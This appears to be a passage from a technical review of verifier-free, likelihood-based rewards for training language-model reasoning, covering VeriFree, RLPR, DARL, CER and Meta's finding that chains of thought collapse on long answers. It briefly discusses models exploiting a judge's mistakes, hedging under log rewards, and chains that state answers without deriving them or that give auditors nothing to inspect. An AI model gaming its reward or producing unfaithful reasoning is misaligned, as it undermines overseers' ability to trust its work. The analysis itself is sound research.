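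Developers can instead use a second language model as the judge. In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) note that this requires a good judge, takes up memory and computing time throughout training, and may lead the model in training to exploit the judge's mistakes. They proposed VeriFree to avoid both kinds of checker.

### How VeriFree works

The model writes eight chains of thought per question, stopping each one where its answer would begin. The training program pastes in the reference answer and reads off $p(a^* \mid q, z)$. The update is then

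$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[A_i\,\nabla \log p(z_i \mid q) + R_i\,\nabla \log p(a^* \mid q, z_i)\Big],$$

where $R_i = p(a^* \mid q, z_i)$ is the probability reward and $A_i$ is $R_i$ minus the average reward of the other chains. The first term makes better-than-average chains more likely. The second is supervised training on the reference answer, and here the probability serves as a weight.

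In LaTRO and single-sample JEPO, the supervised term has the same weight after every chain, including those leading to a wrong result. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this promotes poor reasoning. VeriFree gives such chains little weight because the reference answer is improbable after them. As with JEPO's tighter bound, this helps only until the model has memorized the answer, so VeriFree does little to correct a model that already ignores its chains.

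Pasting in the reference answer, even at a natural place in the text, may produce a token sequence that the model would not have written, because tokenizers can group the same characters differently depending on what follows. VeriFree ends the chain just before the last character of the answer's opening tag, where the grouping is always the same. When Zhou and colleagues cut after the full tag instead, training became unstable.

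### The same goal as exact match, with less noise

Suppose a checker accepts only the exact string $a^*$. The expected outcome reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[\mathbf{1}\{a = a^*\}\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\sum_a p(a \mid q, z)\,\mathbf{1}\{a = a^*\}\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[p(a^* \mid q, z)\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{a = a^*\}$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side is what VeriFree maximizes. The two gradients also have the same expected value, so on average VeriFree pushes the model in the same direction as the exact-match checker would.

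VeriFree gets there with less noise. If a chain gives the reference answer a probability of 0.30, the checker's reward is 1 in 30% of draws and 0 in the rest, a variance of 0.21. VeriFree's reward for that chain is always 0.30. The proof applies the same idea to the gradient. Let $\hat g_{\text{check}}$ be the gradient estimate from one chain and one sampled answer, and $\hat g_{\text{VF}}$ VeriFree's estimate from the chain alone. VeriFree's estimate is the average of the checker's over all the answers the model might give, so the law of total variance yields

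$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_{\text{check}}) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_{\text{check}} \mid z)\big] + \mathrm{Var}(\hat g_{\text{VF}}).$$

The first term on the right can't be negative, so VeriFree's variance is never the larger of the two. The noise from sampling different chains remains.

The equivalence fails when several strings are correct. A good checker accepts both 8/5 and 1.6, but VeriFree rewards only the form in the dataset. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes VeriFree as trading the error of a judge model, which sometimes accepts wrong answers, for that of exact match, which sometimes rejects right ones. The loss seems small, at least for mathematics. When Zhou and colleagues added equivalent correct answers to a set of 12,000 competition problems, accuracy improved only slightly.

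### Four chains, with and without the logarithm

Whether the reward is the probability or its logarithm can determine which chains a model learns to write. The table below shows an invented example with four chains for 17 × 24. The last two columns give each chain's reward minus the group average.

| Chain | Probability of 408 | Probability reward, relative to the mean | Log-probability reward, relative to the mean |
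|---|---|---|---|
| Correct derivation | 0.95 | +0.59 | +2.39 |
| List of three candidate answers | 0.30 | −0.06 | +1.24 |
| Vague plan | 0.20 | −0.16 | +0.83 |
| Wrong result | 0.001 | −0.36 | −4.46 |

The probability reward makes only the correct derivation more likely. The log-probability reward also reinforces the list of candidates and the vague plan, because the wrong result lowers the average logarithm to −2.44. The log-probability reward therefore encourages hedging here, since a chain can avoid the very large penalty for committing to a wrong answer by keeping 408 among several possibilities.

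Both outcomes depend on the rest of the group. If the chain with the wrong result had given 408 a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.001, the candidate list's advantage under the logarithm would fall from +1.24 to +0.26. If the correct derivation were replaced by a chain that gives 408 a probability of 0.05, the candidate list would be the best of the four, and the probability reward would also give it a positive advantage, +0.16. So dropping the logarithm doesn't remove the incentive to hedge on questions that the model can't yet solve. Like the probability reward, JEPO with four samples gives the candidate list a negative advantage in the original example (−0.06), because it averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm.

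### What VeriFree achieved

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 61,000 questions from many subjects. They kept only questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens. Their main baseline used the same setup with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge model, plus penalties for bad formatting and for answers of the wrong length. Three benchmarks tested general reasoning with multiple-choice questions, and six tested mathematics. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and SuperGPQA has graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

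| Model size and benchmark | Before training | With the judge | With VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, MMLU-Pro | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| 4B, MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| 8B, MMLU-Pro | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| 1.7B, SuperGPQA | 17.4 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| 4B, SuperGPQA | 24.7 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| 8B, SuperGPQA | 31.0 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

VeriFree does about as well as the judge here, even though it needs no second model. Results on other benchmarks were mixed. On GPQA, the judge did better for the two smaller models (36.4 against 30.3, and 44.4 against 42.4). For the 8-billion-parameter model, VeriFree raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 6.5 to 25.2, while the judge raised it to 17.8. But on Minerva, a set of quantitative problems with more free-form answers, VeriFree lowered the same model's accuracy from 38.2 to 30.5, while the judge left it almost unchanged at 39.0.

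A model trained without any mathematics questions also improved on mathematics benchmarks, so its gains weren't limited to the subjects in its training questions. Responses on MMLU-Pro grew longer, from 613 to 776 tokens for the largest model. During training, the average probability of the reference answer rose with MMLU-Pro accuracy (a correlation of 0.82), which supports using the probability as a measure of how useful a chain is. None of these experiments altered the chains, so they don't show how much the answers depended on the chains.

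### Why RLPR averages the token probabilities

The limit of seven tokens points to a weakness. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it is usually tiny for a long answer. Even if every token had a probability of 0.9, a 100-token answer would have a probability of about 0.00003. A single unlikely word, such as a synonym for what the model would have written, can also reduce the product to almost zero.

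Yu and colleagues therefore used the mean of the token probabilities in RLPR:

$$r(z) = \frac{1}{|a^*|}\sum_{t} p(a^*_t \mid q, z, a^*_{<t}).$$

RLPR compares two three-token answers. The token probabilities are 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 in the first answer and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 in the second. The products are 0.0063 and 0.0315, a fivefold difference caused by one token that was unlikely in both answers. The means are nearly the same, at 0.54 and 0.55.

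The mean of the token probabilities is steadier than their product, but it is no longer the probability of giving the right answer, so it isn't equivalent to exact match for answers longer than one token. It can also give wrong chains a fairly high score. Suppose a model reads numbers digit by digit and its chain for 17 × 24 ends in 418. When the training program inserts the reference answer, 408, the model might give the 4 a probability of 0.99, the 0 only 0.001, and the final 8 again 0.99, because it has already been shown "40". The product is about 0.001, but the mean is 0.66. A correct chain would still score higher, but by a much smaller margin than with the product.

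Yu and colleagues regard partial credit as an advantage, arguing that 199 is a better answer than 1 when the reference answer is 200. But averaging over tokens measures overlap in the text rather than closeness in value, and 900 shares more digits with 200 than 199 does.

RLPR also leaves out the supervised term. It updates the model on both the chain and the answer the model wrote, but the reward depends only on the chain. For a given chain, the updates from the different answers the model might have written cancel out on average, so RLPR in effect trains only the chain. It therefore lacks the direct training toward the reference answer that could teach a model to ignore its reasoning. Chains and answers still share the same weights, so training the chain could have this effect indirectly.

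Two further corrections are meant to steady training. The first subtracts the no-chain score from each reward and clips the result. The second removes questions whose rewards vary too little, using a threshold that follows a running average of the rewards' standard deviation because the typical spread changes as the model improves. Without the first correction, accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points on TheoremQA, which tests the use of theorems in science problems, and by 2.4 on Minerva. Subtracting the same score from every reward in a group doesn't change the differences between them, so any real benefit must come from the clipping. Without the second correction, accuracy fell by 2.9 points on TheoremQA and 1.4 on Minerva.

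Averaging mattered far more. Replacing the mean with the product cut accuracy from 55.4% to 33.5% on TheoremQA and from 56.5% to 34.2% on Minerva, below the model's accuracy before any training. VeriFree does work with the product, but on short answers, while RLPR trained on answers of any length. Kwiatkowski and colleagues later tested the reward variants side by side, including on long answers.

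### What RLPR achieved

Yu and colleagues trained on about 77,000 questions, none of them mathematical, and averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks. RLPR raised Qwen2.5-7B from 40.9% to 53.6%. Training with a rule-based checker raised it to 52.6%, General Reasoner (a method with a trained judge model) to 52.0%, and their reproduction of VeriFree to 49.4%. RLPR's advantage over the rule-based checker was larger for Llama 3.1 8B (42.3% against 38.5%) and small for Gemma 2 2B (26.0% against 25.3%).

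They also tested the reward directly. Human annotators marked eight responses to each of 50 general and 50 mathematical questions as right or wrong. The researchers measured how well each reward ranked the right responses above the wrong ones. On general questions, the rule-based checker had an AUC of 0.61 and the trained judge 0.69, while *Checking the Checkers* reports about 0.90 for RLPR's reward. On mathematics, the checker and the judge already scored 0.95 and 0.92, which left little room for improvement.

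Even Qwen2.5-0.5B, with only half a billion parameters, ranked responses better than the trained judge when used as the scorer. A model that small can't do much reasoning of its own, so its success suggests that the scorer mostly needs to recognize a result the chain has already stated. That works well for judging whether a response is right, but a chain that states 408 without deriving it could score about as well as one with correct working.

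Other groups ranked the methods differently. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested them in *DARL* on seven benchmarks of logic puzzles, programming and writing, and VeriFree averaged 43.6 against 37.0 for RLPR. Xiao and colleagues compared VeriFree with exact match, which should have the same expected reward. Exact match scored higher on average over six benchmarks after training on general questions (46.5% against 44.9% for a 4-billion-parameter model), but VeriFree scored higher after training on mathematics questions (45.5% against 40.5%). They selected the general questions by subject and difficulty rather than by answer length, which may have hurt VeriFree, but two rewards with the same expected value can still produce quite different models.

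### Does rewarding right answers teach sound reasoning?

If a likelihood reward is used in place of an outcome reward, arguments about outcome rewards may also apply to it. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that rewarding right answers also favors sound reasoning. They call a chain correct if it is logically accurate and complete. "Complete" here means that no step is missing, so the question may still add information about the answer that the chain lacks.

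Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a sound chain leads to the right answer, $\beta$ the chance that an unsound one does, and $s$ the share of chains that are sound. They assume that $\alpha > \beta$. The average outcome reward is then $s\alpha + (1-s)\beta$. Subtracting it from $\alpha$ and from $\beta$ and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards gives the expected advantages in a large group:

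$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-s)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{-s(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

On average, sound chains have a positive advantage and unsound chains have a negative one, so training makes sound chains more common. This also holds for VeriFree if there is only one correct string, because its average reward is again $\alpha$ after sound chains and $\beta$ after unsound ones. It may not hold for the log-probability reward, because the average logarithm would have to be higher after sound chains, and a few sound chains that give the reference answer a tiny probability could make it lower.

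The argument is about averages. With $s = 0.3$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the expected advantage is +0.70 for sound chains and −0.30 for unsound ones. But the 40% of unsound chains that reach the right answer each get +0.90, the same as a sound chain that reaches it. Training therefore discourages unsound reasoning only to the extent that it leads to wrong answers. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that when a model's biases happen to produce right answers, training may reinforce incorrect chains.

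Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with an outcome reward on mathematics. Earlier work had found that the model without this training catches up when both models get enough attempts per question and only one attempt has to reach the right answer. Wen and colleagues also required that attempt's chain of thought to be correct, as judged by an 8-billion-parameter model that checked each chain several times. By this standard, the trained model stayed ahead on the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025, even with 1,024 attempts. The difference was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

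They also repeated the training and tracked the share of right answers that came with correct chains. This share rose from the first steps, as the theory predicts. But after 180 steps, when the model answered nearly all the easy training questions correctly, a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. This also fits the theory, because when unsound chains almost always reach the right answer, $\alpha - \beta$ is close to zero and training does little to improve them.

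This is fairly good evidence that outcome rewards make reasoning more correct, at least on hard mathematics. It does not establish whether the reasoning is faithful, because the judge assessed the chains without altering them to test whether the answers depended on them.

The proof also works for any property of a chain that correlates with right answers. Wen and colleagues replace "correct" and "incorrect" with "long" and "short" to explain why chains grow during training. Using "faithful" and "unfaithful" instead would require showing that faithful chains reach right answers more often. That is plausible for questions where the model needs its written steps, but doubtful where it can answer without them. In hint tests, training with outcome rewards made chains only modestly more faithful before the gains leveled off. Later work measured faithfulness under such rewards more directly.

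### Repairs from 2026

DARL tries to fix overfitting to the wording of the reference answer. It adds a small bonus to RLPR's reward when the model's own answer has a slightly lower mean token probability than the reference answer after the same chain. The idea is that two answers with similar probabilities probably mean the same thing, so the model should be free to use either. The reward is

$$(1-\beta)\,r(a^*) + \beta\,\Delta r \quad \text{if } \Delta r \le r(a^*)/\gamma,$$

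where $r$ is the mean token probability, $\Delta r = \max(r(a^*) - r(a), 0)$, and $\beta$ now stands for the weight of the bonus. Beyond the limit, the bonus is zero. The default settings are $\beta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 10$.

With Qwen2.5-7B, DARL improved on RLPR by 1.3 points on six reasoning benchmarks and by 9.5 points (from 37.0 to 46.5) on the seven benchmarks of puzzles, programming and writing. The bonus seems to explain only part of the larger gain. On three of those seven benchmarks, DARL averaged 62.6 with the bonus and 59.2 without it, while the RLPR model in the main comparison averaged about 52.8. Huang and colleagues also found that DARL gives reworded versions of the reference answer a higher likelihood than RLPR does, as they intended. These results don't show whether the answer depends on the chain, since the bonus only allows more variation in the form of the answer.

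Conditional Expectation Reward, or CER, addresses the all-or-nothing scoring of exact match and rule-based checkers. Xiao and colleagues let the model write its own answer $a$, then ask how likely the reference answer is after the kinds of chains that tend to produce $a$. They estimate this from $M$ sampled chains:

$$\rho(a, a^*) \approx \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M} p(a \mid q, z_j)\, p(a^* \mid q, z_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} p(a \mid q, z_j)}.$$

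This is the average probability of the reference answer, with most weight on chains that make $a$ likely. For a question whose answer was 14, the answer 14 scored 0.752, 13 scored 0.313 and 94 scored 0.00004. The formula doesn't measure numerical distance. It gives 13 credit because chains after which the model might say 13 also make 14 fairly likely. Xiao and colleagues instead attribute this credit to 13 being close to 14.

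The exact version of CER has the same expected value as the exact-match reward. After training on general questions, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 48.7% over six benchmarks with CER, 47.7% with a trained judge and 47.6% with a rule-based checker. With mathematics questions, CER and the rule-based checker were about level, at 47.6% and 47.7%. Training took 67 hours with CER, 59 with VeriFree and 45 with exact match.

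CER is closer to an outcome reward than VeriFree and RLPR are, which is a drawback for faithfulness. It always gives two chains that end in the same answer the same reward, even if one makes that answer nearly certain and the other makes it much less likely. VeriFree and RLPR would reward the two chains differently, and this sensitivity to the chain is the main reason to expect a likelihood reward to produce any faithfulness.

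*GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) starts from the log-probability reward but varies the credit each token gets, instead of applying a single score to the whole chain. It compares each token's probability when the prompt contains the reference answer with its probability under the original model without the answer. Tokens that are more likely with the answer get somewhat more credit, and the others get somewhat less. The adjustment can't turn a reward into a penalty, and at the setting that worked best it changes a token's credit by at most 10%.

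In their main comparison, training with a right-or-wrong reward and with the plain log-probability reward gave the same average on mathematics and science (31.5%), and the log-probability reward did better on general benchmarks (36.4% against 34.6%). Any hedging the logarithm encourages therefore did not lower accuracy there. GeneralThinker reached 34.0% on mathematics and science and 37.0% on general benchmarks. When the researchers removed the limits on the adjustment, training became unstable and the score on general benchmarks fell to 34.3%.

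Piao and Park warn that their token scores may not reflect what each token causally contributes, and may favor cues that give the answer away. For example, in a chain for 17 × 24, an early mention of 408 becomes much more likely once the prompt contains the answer, so it would get extra credit whether or not any working led to it. This pushes the model toward chains it would write if it already knew the answer, much as STaR's rationalization did.

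## Long answers: Meta's comparison, where the reasoning shrank to almost nothing

Most of the evidence so far comes from answers of a few tokens, but researchers developed the likelihood reward largely for long answers that no program can check. Kwiatkowski and colleagues, most of them at Meta, compared the main variants on short and long answers. All the rewards raised accuracy by similar amounts on short answers. When the answers were long, the models that learned to predict the reference answers well ended up writing almost no chain of thought, a pattern known as chain collapse.

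The team trained two small instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B. The short answers came from two sets of mathematics problems, MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000). The long answers came from NuminaProof (about 50,000 theorems with proofs) and Alpaca (about 50,000 general instructions with mostly long replies). The models sampled 32 chains per question for short answers and four for long ones, with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

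The rewards were the log-probability reward, the same reward divided by the answer's length, VeriFree's probability reward, RLPR's mean token probability, and JEPO with four chains. All of them kept the supervised term, which the original RLPR leaves out. The two baselines were an outcome reward for exact matches and supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers without a chain of thought.

### Short answers: similar accuracy, different confidence

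The researchers measured accuracy in two ways. For greedy accuracy, the model always writes its most probable next token. For sampled accuracy, it draws each token according to the probabilities. They also measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the reference answer:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{|a^*|}\log p(a^* \mid q, z)\Big).$$

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Lower is better. These are the results for Llama on MATH:

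| Training | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.1% | 10.8% | 67.3 |
| Outcome reward | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 |
| Probability reward | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 |
| Mean token probability | 44.0% | 38.4% | 3.0 |
| Log-probability reward | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 |
| Fine-tuning without a chain | 14.4% | 10.0% | 2.6 |

In all four combinations of model and dataset, the greedy accuracies of the different rewards were within four percentage points of each other. For Qwen on DeepScaleR, the log-probability reward scored slightly lower than the outcome reward (37.9% against 38.3%), although the paper concludes that every likelihood reward beat the outcome reward. With only two runs per setting, differences this small are weak evidence that one reward is better than another.

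The log-probability reward did much worse than the outcome reward on sampled accuracy but much better on perplexity. For Qwen on DeepScaleR, its sampled accuracy was 25.8%, compared with 38.6% for the outcome reward, and its perplexity was 1.8, compared with 34.9.

Both differences have the same cause. Suppose a model can narrow a question down to two answers, one with a 60% chance of being right and the other with 40%. The probability reward is highest if the model puts all its probability on the first answer, which gives an average reward of 0.60. Splitting the probability 60–40 would give only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Under the log-probability reward, putting everything on the first answer gives minus infinity whenever the second is right, so the 60–40 split is best. Under greedy decoding, both models give the first answer and are right 60% of the time. Under sampling, the model trained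 on probability is still right 60% of the time, but the one trained on log-probability is right only 52% of the time. Training on log-probability therefore leads to fewer confident errors, but the model sometimes samples the answer it gives less probability.

JEPO averages probabilities before taking the logarithm, so it should fall in between. With four chains per question, its sampled accuracy was indeed higher than the log-probability reward's in all four combinations, for example 42.6% against 36.4% for Qwen on MATH. There was no clear difference in greedy accuracy. Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that JEPO's extra complexity isn't worthwhile in their setting.

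Log-probability training also made the reference answer's likelihood depend less on which chain the model wrote. For Llama on MATH, averaging over 32 chains instead of using one raised the log-probability per token by 0.11 nats after log-probability training and by 0.65 nats after training with the probability reward. As with JEPO's bound, a small gap can mean that the chains are consistently good or that the answer depends little on them. Less extreme predictions would also shrink the gap. But the chains clearly mattered on MATH, because fine-tuning without them left accuracy at 14.4%.

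### Long answers: the chains disappear

The results on proofs were very different:

| Training | Llama: perplexity | Llama: tokens in chain | Qwen: perplexity | Qwen: tokens in chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.62 | 474 | 3.27 | 226 |
| Log-probability reward | 3.04 | 9 | 2.77 | 5 |
| Mean token probability | 3.05 | 9 | 2.78 | 10 |
| JEPO | 3.04 | 34 | 2.78 | 14 |
| Probability reward | 3.62 | 470 | 3.27 | 225 |
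| Fine-tuning without a chain | 3.04 | 5 | 2.77 | 5 |

The lengths include formatting tokens, which account for all five tokens in the last row, so Qwen's chains were practically empty after log-probability training. On Alpaca, the same reward cut the chains from 134 to 14 tokens for Llama and from 84 to 17 for Qwen, and perplexity again matched that of fine-tuning without a chain.

With the chain gone, only the supervised term still affects the model, so the training amounts to ordinary fine-tuning. The log-probability of the proofs was identical to four decimal places whether the researchers used one chain or averaged over 32, so which chain the model wrote made practically no difference. An auditor can't learn from such a chain how the model arrived at the proof, although nothing in the chain is misleading.

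The mean token probability also led to the collapse, so the logarithm is not the cause. The probability reward preserved the chains on proofs only because a whole proof has a probability of almost zero after any chain, so the models learned nothing from the reward. On Alpaca, the same reward shortened the chains with little gain in perplexity. Qwen's chains fell to 17 tokens while its perplexity improved only from 4.04 to 3.66, compared with 2.44 for fine-tuning.

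The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites these experiments when it cautions that apparent gains may come partly from shorter chains rather than better reasoning.

### Why shorter chains scored better

To find the cause, Kwiatkowski and colleagues took 100 problems from each of two datasets and had the untrained Llama model write 1,000 chains for every problem. For a given proof, shorter chains tended to go with a higher log-probability of the reference answer. When the chains from all the problems were pooled, length and log-probability had a slightly positive correlation instead. But group comparison only compares chains for the same question, so the correlation within each question drives training.

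On MATH, the log-probability reward also favored shorter chains at first, and the chains shortened early in training, then recovered. Llama's ended at 299 tokens, close to the original 327, and Qwen's grew from 218 to 533 on DeepScaleR. With the probability reward, the correlation between chain length and reward within questions was slightly positive on MATH, and the chains did not shorten early on.

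The researchers tried three remedies for the collapse on long answers. The first was a length penalty that adds

$$r \cdot \min(|z| - l_0,\, 0)$$

to the reward, so that each token missing below a threshold $l_0$ costs $r$. They tried thresholds from 100 to 500 tokens and set $r$ to roughly offset what a model had gained by shortening its chains in the first 40 steps. The second was a stronger KL penalty for drifting away from the original model. Both remedies kept the chains longer, but the reference answers became less likely as the chains grew.

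The third remedy was a warm start. Before training, the model predicted the reference answer better directly after the question than after a chain. The researchers therefore had Llama write chains for the proofs and trained it to predict the reference proofs after them, without training it to write the chains. When reinforcement learning started from this model, the chains settled at around 100 to 200 tokens. Perplexity still only matched fine-tuning, so the chains no longer made the predictions worse but didn't improve them.

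Kwiatkowski and colleagues offer two hypotheses. One is that long chains take longer to learn, because it is hard to tell from a single reward which of several hundred tokens helped. Short chains would then have an early advantage that disappears with enough training. The researchers object that this does not explain why the probability reward caused no dip on MATH, and that it suggests length penalties should have helped. The other hypothesis is that the model can reason inside its layers while it writes a long answer, but a short answer has too few tokens for that. They propose testing this on datasets with answers of intermediate length.

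A simpler explanation would also fit. When a model scores a reference proof, it predicts each token from the text before it, including all the earlier lines of the correct proof. If the reference answer for 17 × 24 were "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, so the product is 408", the answer would contain the working, and a chain of thought before it could hardly make 408 more likely. A model writing its own proof doesn't have those correct lines, so a plan might help it more than the likelihood suggests.

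### Were the chains really useless?

Dropping the chains was the right choice by Meta's own measure, because it made the reference answers more likely. Every attempt to keep the chains either lowered that likelihood or did no better than fine-tuning.

But this only shows that the chains the models were writing at the time did not help. On MATH, shorter chains were also better at first, yet the models finished with long chains and about three times the accuracy of fine-tuning without chains. Training on proofs may have stopped too early, since JEPO eventually beat fine-tuning in a run about ten times as long. Collapse also makes later recovery harder, because once the sampled chains are all nearly empty, they earn nearly the same reward and the model has little to learn from. The researchers measured only how likely the reference proofs were, so the results don't show whether a chain would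 have helped the models write correct proofs.

Training can also shorten chains that do help. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used an outcome reward to train models on yes-or-no judgments about safety and quality guidelines at Netflix. On one task, judging whether a user's query was sensitive, Qwen2.5-7B's macro-F1 score, which weights both classes equally, was 0.748 without a chain and 0.805 with one. Reinforcement learning then cut the chains from about 300 to 170 tokens, and the score fell to 0.749.

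The same researchers tried a length penalty of the same form as Meta's. The chains grew to about 990 tokens but were mostly filler, and the score was 0.760. A length bonus given only for correct answers worked much better, with a score of 0.851 at about 980 tokens. So the failure of Meta's length penalty is weak evidence that longer chains could not have helped. Long answers have no simple test of correctness, but a comparable rule could reward only chains that make the reference answer more likely than it is without a chain.

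### A reward for planning stories

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, used a rule much like this, although without a bonus for length. They called it VR-CLI, for verifiable rewards via completion likelihood improvement. A model reads a sketch of a novel, a summary of the story so far, notes on the characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasons about this material and ends with a detailed plan for the next chapter. A frozen copy of the model then serves as the scorer and measures how much the plan improves its prediction of the real chapter:

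$$I = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(\text{chapter} \mid \text{story, plan})}{\mathrm{PPL}(\text{chapter} \mid \text{story})}\right).$$

A plan gets a reward of 0 if the improvement is below 0.05%, 0.5 if it is between 0.05% and 1%, 0.9 if it is between 1% and 2%, and 1 above that. These thresholds keep the no-plan score from canceling out. If every plan for a chapter makes the prediction worse, they all get 0 and the model doesn't change. Meta's reward would instead reinforce the least harmful chain, which tends to be short. An empty plan also gets 0 under VR-CLI.

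The data came from 30 books published in 2024 or later, with 1,004 chapters used for training and 181 from other books used for testing. In preliminary tests, the untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's plans made the real chapters slightly harder to predict (by 0.06%), so the starting point was no better than Meta's. After training, the average improvement ranged from 0.60% for historical fiction to 1.68% for science fiction, compared with −0.33% and 0.68% for untrained reasoning. These gains are small for each token, but over a chapter of 2,000 tokens, an improvement of 1.68% amounts to about 34 nats.

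Gurung and Lapata also had people who work in creative writing compare the frozen model's chapters. From these choices, they estimated that a reader would have a 76.5% chance of preferring a chapter written with a plan from a trained model over one written without a plan, and a 64.7% chance of preferring it over one written with a plan from an untrained model. Each comparison rested on about 20 judgments, so the second result could easily be chance. Across 60 judgments, the perplexity improvement correlated at 0.33 with readers' preferences, so it is a usable but rough guide to quality. The benefit was smaller with a 3-billion-parameter model, the size Meta used.

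*Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), a follow-up, reports that a model trained with this reward often produced repetitive reasoning. Its remedy is to subtract from the reward a weighted version of the improvement that the same plan brings to a random chapter from another book. This penalizes general advice that would suit any chapter, and unlike a no-plan score, the subtracted term doesn't cancel out within the group.

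Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *OPERA*, also report gains on creative writing, but most of them came before reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 reasoning examples raised its average score on five benchmarks from 20.9 to 44.3, and reinforcement learning then added only 2.7 points. The reward combined how the reference text's likelihood ranked within the group with how many reflection steps (marked by words such as "wait") raised that likelihood. Qwen3-8B trained with the ranking alone did about as well on the four writing tests as it had after fine-tuning.

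### Thinking before a single token

In RLP, Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied the log-probability reward to ordinary text during the last phase of pretraining. They chose one token at random from each document and had the model write 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each before predicting it. They updated the model only through the thoughts, without any supervised training on the text.

On an average of mathematics and science benchmarks, this raised Qwen3-1.7B from 30.3% to 36.0%, while continued ordinary pretraining on the same text raised it to 30.9%. After identical post-training, the first model still scored higher, at 42.5% against 39.9%. In a separate test with equal total computation, ordinary pretraining used about 35 times as much text but scored lower (38.0% against 43.4%).

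For Nemotron-Nano-12B, a larger model with a different architecture, the average rose from 42.8% to 61.3%. After post-training, the lead over the conventionally trained version shrank to 2.8 points (68.1% against 65.3%), so standard post-training would have supplied much of the initial gain anyway.

Long thoughts were essential in these experiments. When the researchers capped them at 64 tokens, Qwen's average score fell to 11.5%, below the 34.0% it scored before training. The average was 24.7% with a cap of 512 tokens, 38.9% with 1,024 and 42.2% with 2,048.

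Hatamizadeh and colleagues also prove that when every thought makes the prediction worse, reinforcing the least harmful one still increases the expected reward. This is correct, but it doesn't rule out collapse. If the least harmful thought is the shortest, the reward rises as the thoughts disappear, which is what happened at Meta. In their worked example, the least harmful thought becomes helpful by the third round, but only because they chose the rewards that way.

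Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, give better evidence that chains that hurt a model's predictions can come to help them. Their method, RPT, also has a model reason before predicting the next token, but the reward is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. They trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 4,428 competition problems and their solutions, using only tokens that were hard for a smaller model to predict. On the easiest of three test sets, before this training, the model predicted 41.6% of tokens correctly without a chain and only 3.3% with one, perhaps partly because the task was unfamiliar. After training, it predicted 45.1% correctly with a chain. On the hardest set, the corresponding figures were 20.4%, 1.4% and 23.8%.

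Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-1.7B with the same documents. RLP averaged 43.4% and RPT 41.7%, even though RPT rewarded more tokens per document. The log-probability reward can therefore work on ordinary text without an outcome reward and without the reasoning collapsing.

### What could explain the difference

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Text to predict | Supervised training on that text | Measure of success |
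|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's long answers | A whole proof or reply | Yes | Perplexity of the reference answer |
| VR-CLI | A whole chapter | No | Readers' preferences, perplexity |
| RLP | One random token | No | Exam-style benchmarks |
| RPT | One hard token | No | Token accuracy, benchmarks |

The supervised term is a strong candidate for why the reasoning shrank. It let Meta's models raise the likelihood of the reference answers without writing better chains, and this worked best when there was no chain between the question and the answer. In VR-CLI the scorer is frozen, so only a better plan can raise the reward. RLP updates the model only through the thoughts, although the thoughts and the predictions share the same weights. However, removing the supervised term has a drawback, as Tang and colleagues found when they trained JEPO on proofs.

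The length of the predicted text probably matters too. When the model predicts a single token, it can write out its reasoning only in the chain, whereas a long proof contains its own reasoning. But length can't be the whole explanation, because VR-CLI worked on entire chapters. There, the model had to condense a lot of story material into a plan, which may have made the chain more useful than it was before a proof.

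The contrast also looks sharper than it is because the two papers measure success differently. RLP's benchmark scores show that training on ordinary text taught models to write chains that help with exam questions. Meta measured whether a chain helps to predict a long proof, which those scores don't test.

To separate these explanations, one could repeat Meta's proof experiments with a frozen scorer and reward only chains that beat the no-chain score. The models could then no longer gain by fine-tuning on the proofs or by dropping their chains. If they still found no helpful chains after a long run, the case that proofs of this kind don't benefit from a chain would be much stronger.

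## Reasoning that states or guesses the answer without deriving it

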